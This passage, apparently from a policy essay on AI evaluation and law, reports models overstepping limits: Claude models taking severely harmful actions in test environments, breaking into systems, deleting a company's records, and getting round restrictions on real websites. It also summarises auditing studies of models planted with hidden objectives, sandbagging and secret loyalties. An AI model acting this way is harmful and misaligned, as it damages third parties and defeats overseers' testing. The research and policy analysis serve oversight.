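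When Anthropic first built an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Repeating the earlier tests would not have revealed this, because the behaviour was common in the new situation, which those tests did not include. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to take such an action in about 30% of runs. Each time, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems remains uncertain.

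One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported milder cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Some of these actions happened during evaluations, so testing revealed the tendency, but only by letting Claude act on other people's websites.

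Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like real use. Williams and colleagues faced the same trade-off with coding agents, and had another language model imitate the replies that real software would give. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. Such simulations may eventually make safe tests more realistic, though this one copied sessions that had already taken place.

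### Looking inside the model

If a tendency leaves a trace in a model's activations, an inspector might find it without creating the situation that triggers it. Researchers test this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues gave teams a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that graded its answers. Teams identified the objective, partly with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into components that people can often interpret.

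Larger exercises have been less encouraging. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model and trained those versions not to disclose them. The auditor, an AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding a capability during a test. One team at the AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to work out which.

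| Exercise | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Transcripts, prompts and activations, for 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Further training of the models, for another 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

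In AuditBench, tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools, which need no access to the model's internals. The activation tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, and hardly changed it on some others. The auditing agent often ignored or misunderstood useful evidence that a tool produced, so a better auditor might get more out of the same access.

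The human auditors' main problem was false alarms. In phase one, they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Their opponents had tried to confuse them, as a dishonest developer might. Five models are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Being allowed to train the models helped the auditors find the sandbagger they had missed, which suggests that regulators should ask for the same access.

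AI auditors also raise false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read a model's answers to questions about itself and reported any hidden trait it could find. When the questions were direct, it reported a hidden trait in 92% of its attempts on an ordinary model with nothing planted in it. Even if it had flagged every altered model, it would have been only about 1.1 times as likely to flag an altered model as the ordinary one. With prompts that encouraged honesty, it still flagged the ordinary model about half the time. Most of the false alarms under direct questioning described a vague wish to keep users engaged, which a careful inspector could learn to discount.

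Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools for reading activations still worked far better on some models than on others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural tendency would arise.

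How well testing works also depends on which tendency the testers are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about patients. Access to the models' internals helped auditors find a bias about race, but one technique made them worse at finding a bias about age. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones at all.

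### Could a pattern inside a model be a legal test?

Suppose a law banned any model whose activations lay too far along the persona vector for malice. Training produces this property and an inspector has to run the model to see it, so it would not be a design feature. But the inspector could measure it on ordinary questions, without provoking malicious behaviour. A numerical limit would also be easier to apply than a judgement about what the model might do.

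The findings on planted quirks make such a limit hard to defend. Two models might behave equally badly but give very different readings because their developers trained them differently, so the law would ban one and allow the other. The limit would also give developers a reason to train models to produce lower readings. As with penalties on written reasoning, that training could give regulators a low reading from a model that still behaves badly.

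A suspicious pattern is more useful as a reason to investigate. Anthropic used one this way in its assessment of the break-ins. The activations only weakly suggested that Mythos 5's internal state differed from what it said about being in a simulation. The company got stronger evidence by re-running the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. A court could assess an experiment like that much more easily than a disputed reading of activations.

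### How current rules use the evidence

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a model's propensities as possible sources of risk, but does not ban a model for having one. Developers who follow the code have to look for such propensities and reduce the risks they find. The code is voluntary, but it gives detailed guidance on complying with binding duties in the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving developers so much discretion, and industry a large part in writing the standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents.

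Outside evaluators can check some of the developers' work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the break-ins independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

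METR has far more access than an auditor with a chat window would, which can reveal tendencies that appear only in internal use. But Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, so a regulator who relied on such investigations would need a legal right to the same access.

### Ban the behaviour, require precautions, or make someone pay

Legislators could use evidence from finished systems in bans, duties to take precautions, or rules about who pays for harm. The break-ins are a useful case for testing all three approaches.

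A behavioural prohibition would make it illegal to release a model that attacks systems without permission. It would apply whatever the model's architecture or training, and developers could comply in any way that worked. Such a law works best when testers can provoke the behaviour on request and recognise it at once, as with nudification. It typically fails when a model is certified without being tested in a situation that would provoke the behaviour. Mythos 5 could have passed a legally required test based on Anthropic's earlier exercises, and its customers would have had an official reason to trust it.

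Duties of process require a developer to work through four stages identified by Reed and colleagues: finding risks, adding safeguards, watching for failures and improving the safeguards. Their great advantage is that they continue after release, so they cover tendencies that nobody knew about at the time. After the break-ins, Anthropic added tests for misconfigured exercises, strengthened its monitoring and set new requirements for its testing partners. A law could require such steps. The weakness is that the developer largely decides which risks to look for, so it can complete all four stages and keep excellent records while addressing the wrong risks.

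Holding developers liable for outcomes requires no list of behaviours or precautions. A developer that has to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of, and it usually knows more about the model than anyone else. The company whose records Claude deleted would also receive compensation, which neither of the other approaches provides by itself.

But responsibility for a tool or an agent normally depends on what its owner could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that people can't foresee many AI errors unless they can see how the AI reaches its decisions. The necessary knowledge may also be split between companies, with the developer knowing a model's weaknesses and the customer knowing how it will be used. The victim may then find that nobody is legally at fault, which other scholars call an "accountability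 gap".

The break-ins might not fall into that gap, because Anthropic had already described milder recklessness in its models. A tendency that had never appeared before would be a harder case. Legislators could make developers pay even for harm they could not have foreseen, which would help the owner of the deleted records. It would do much less about the disaster that Cohen and colleagues fear, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to sue.
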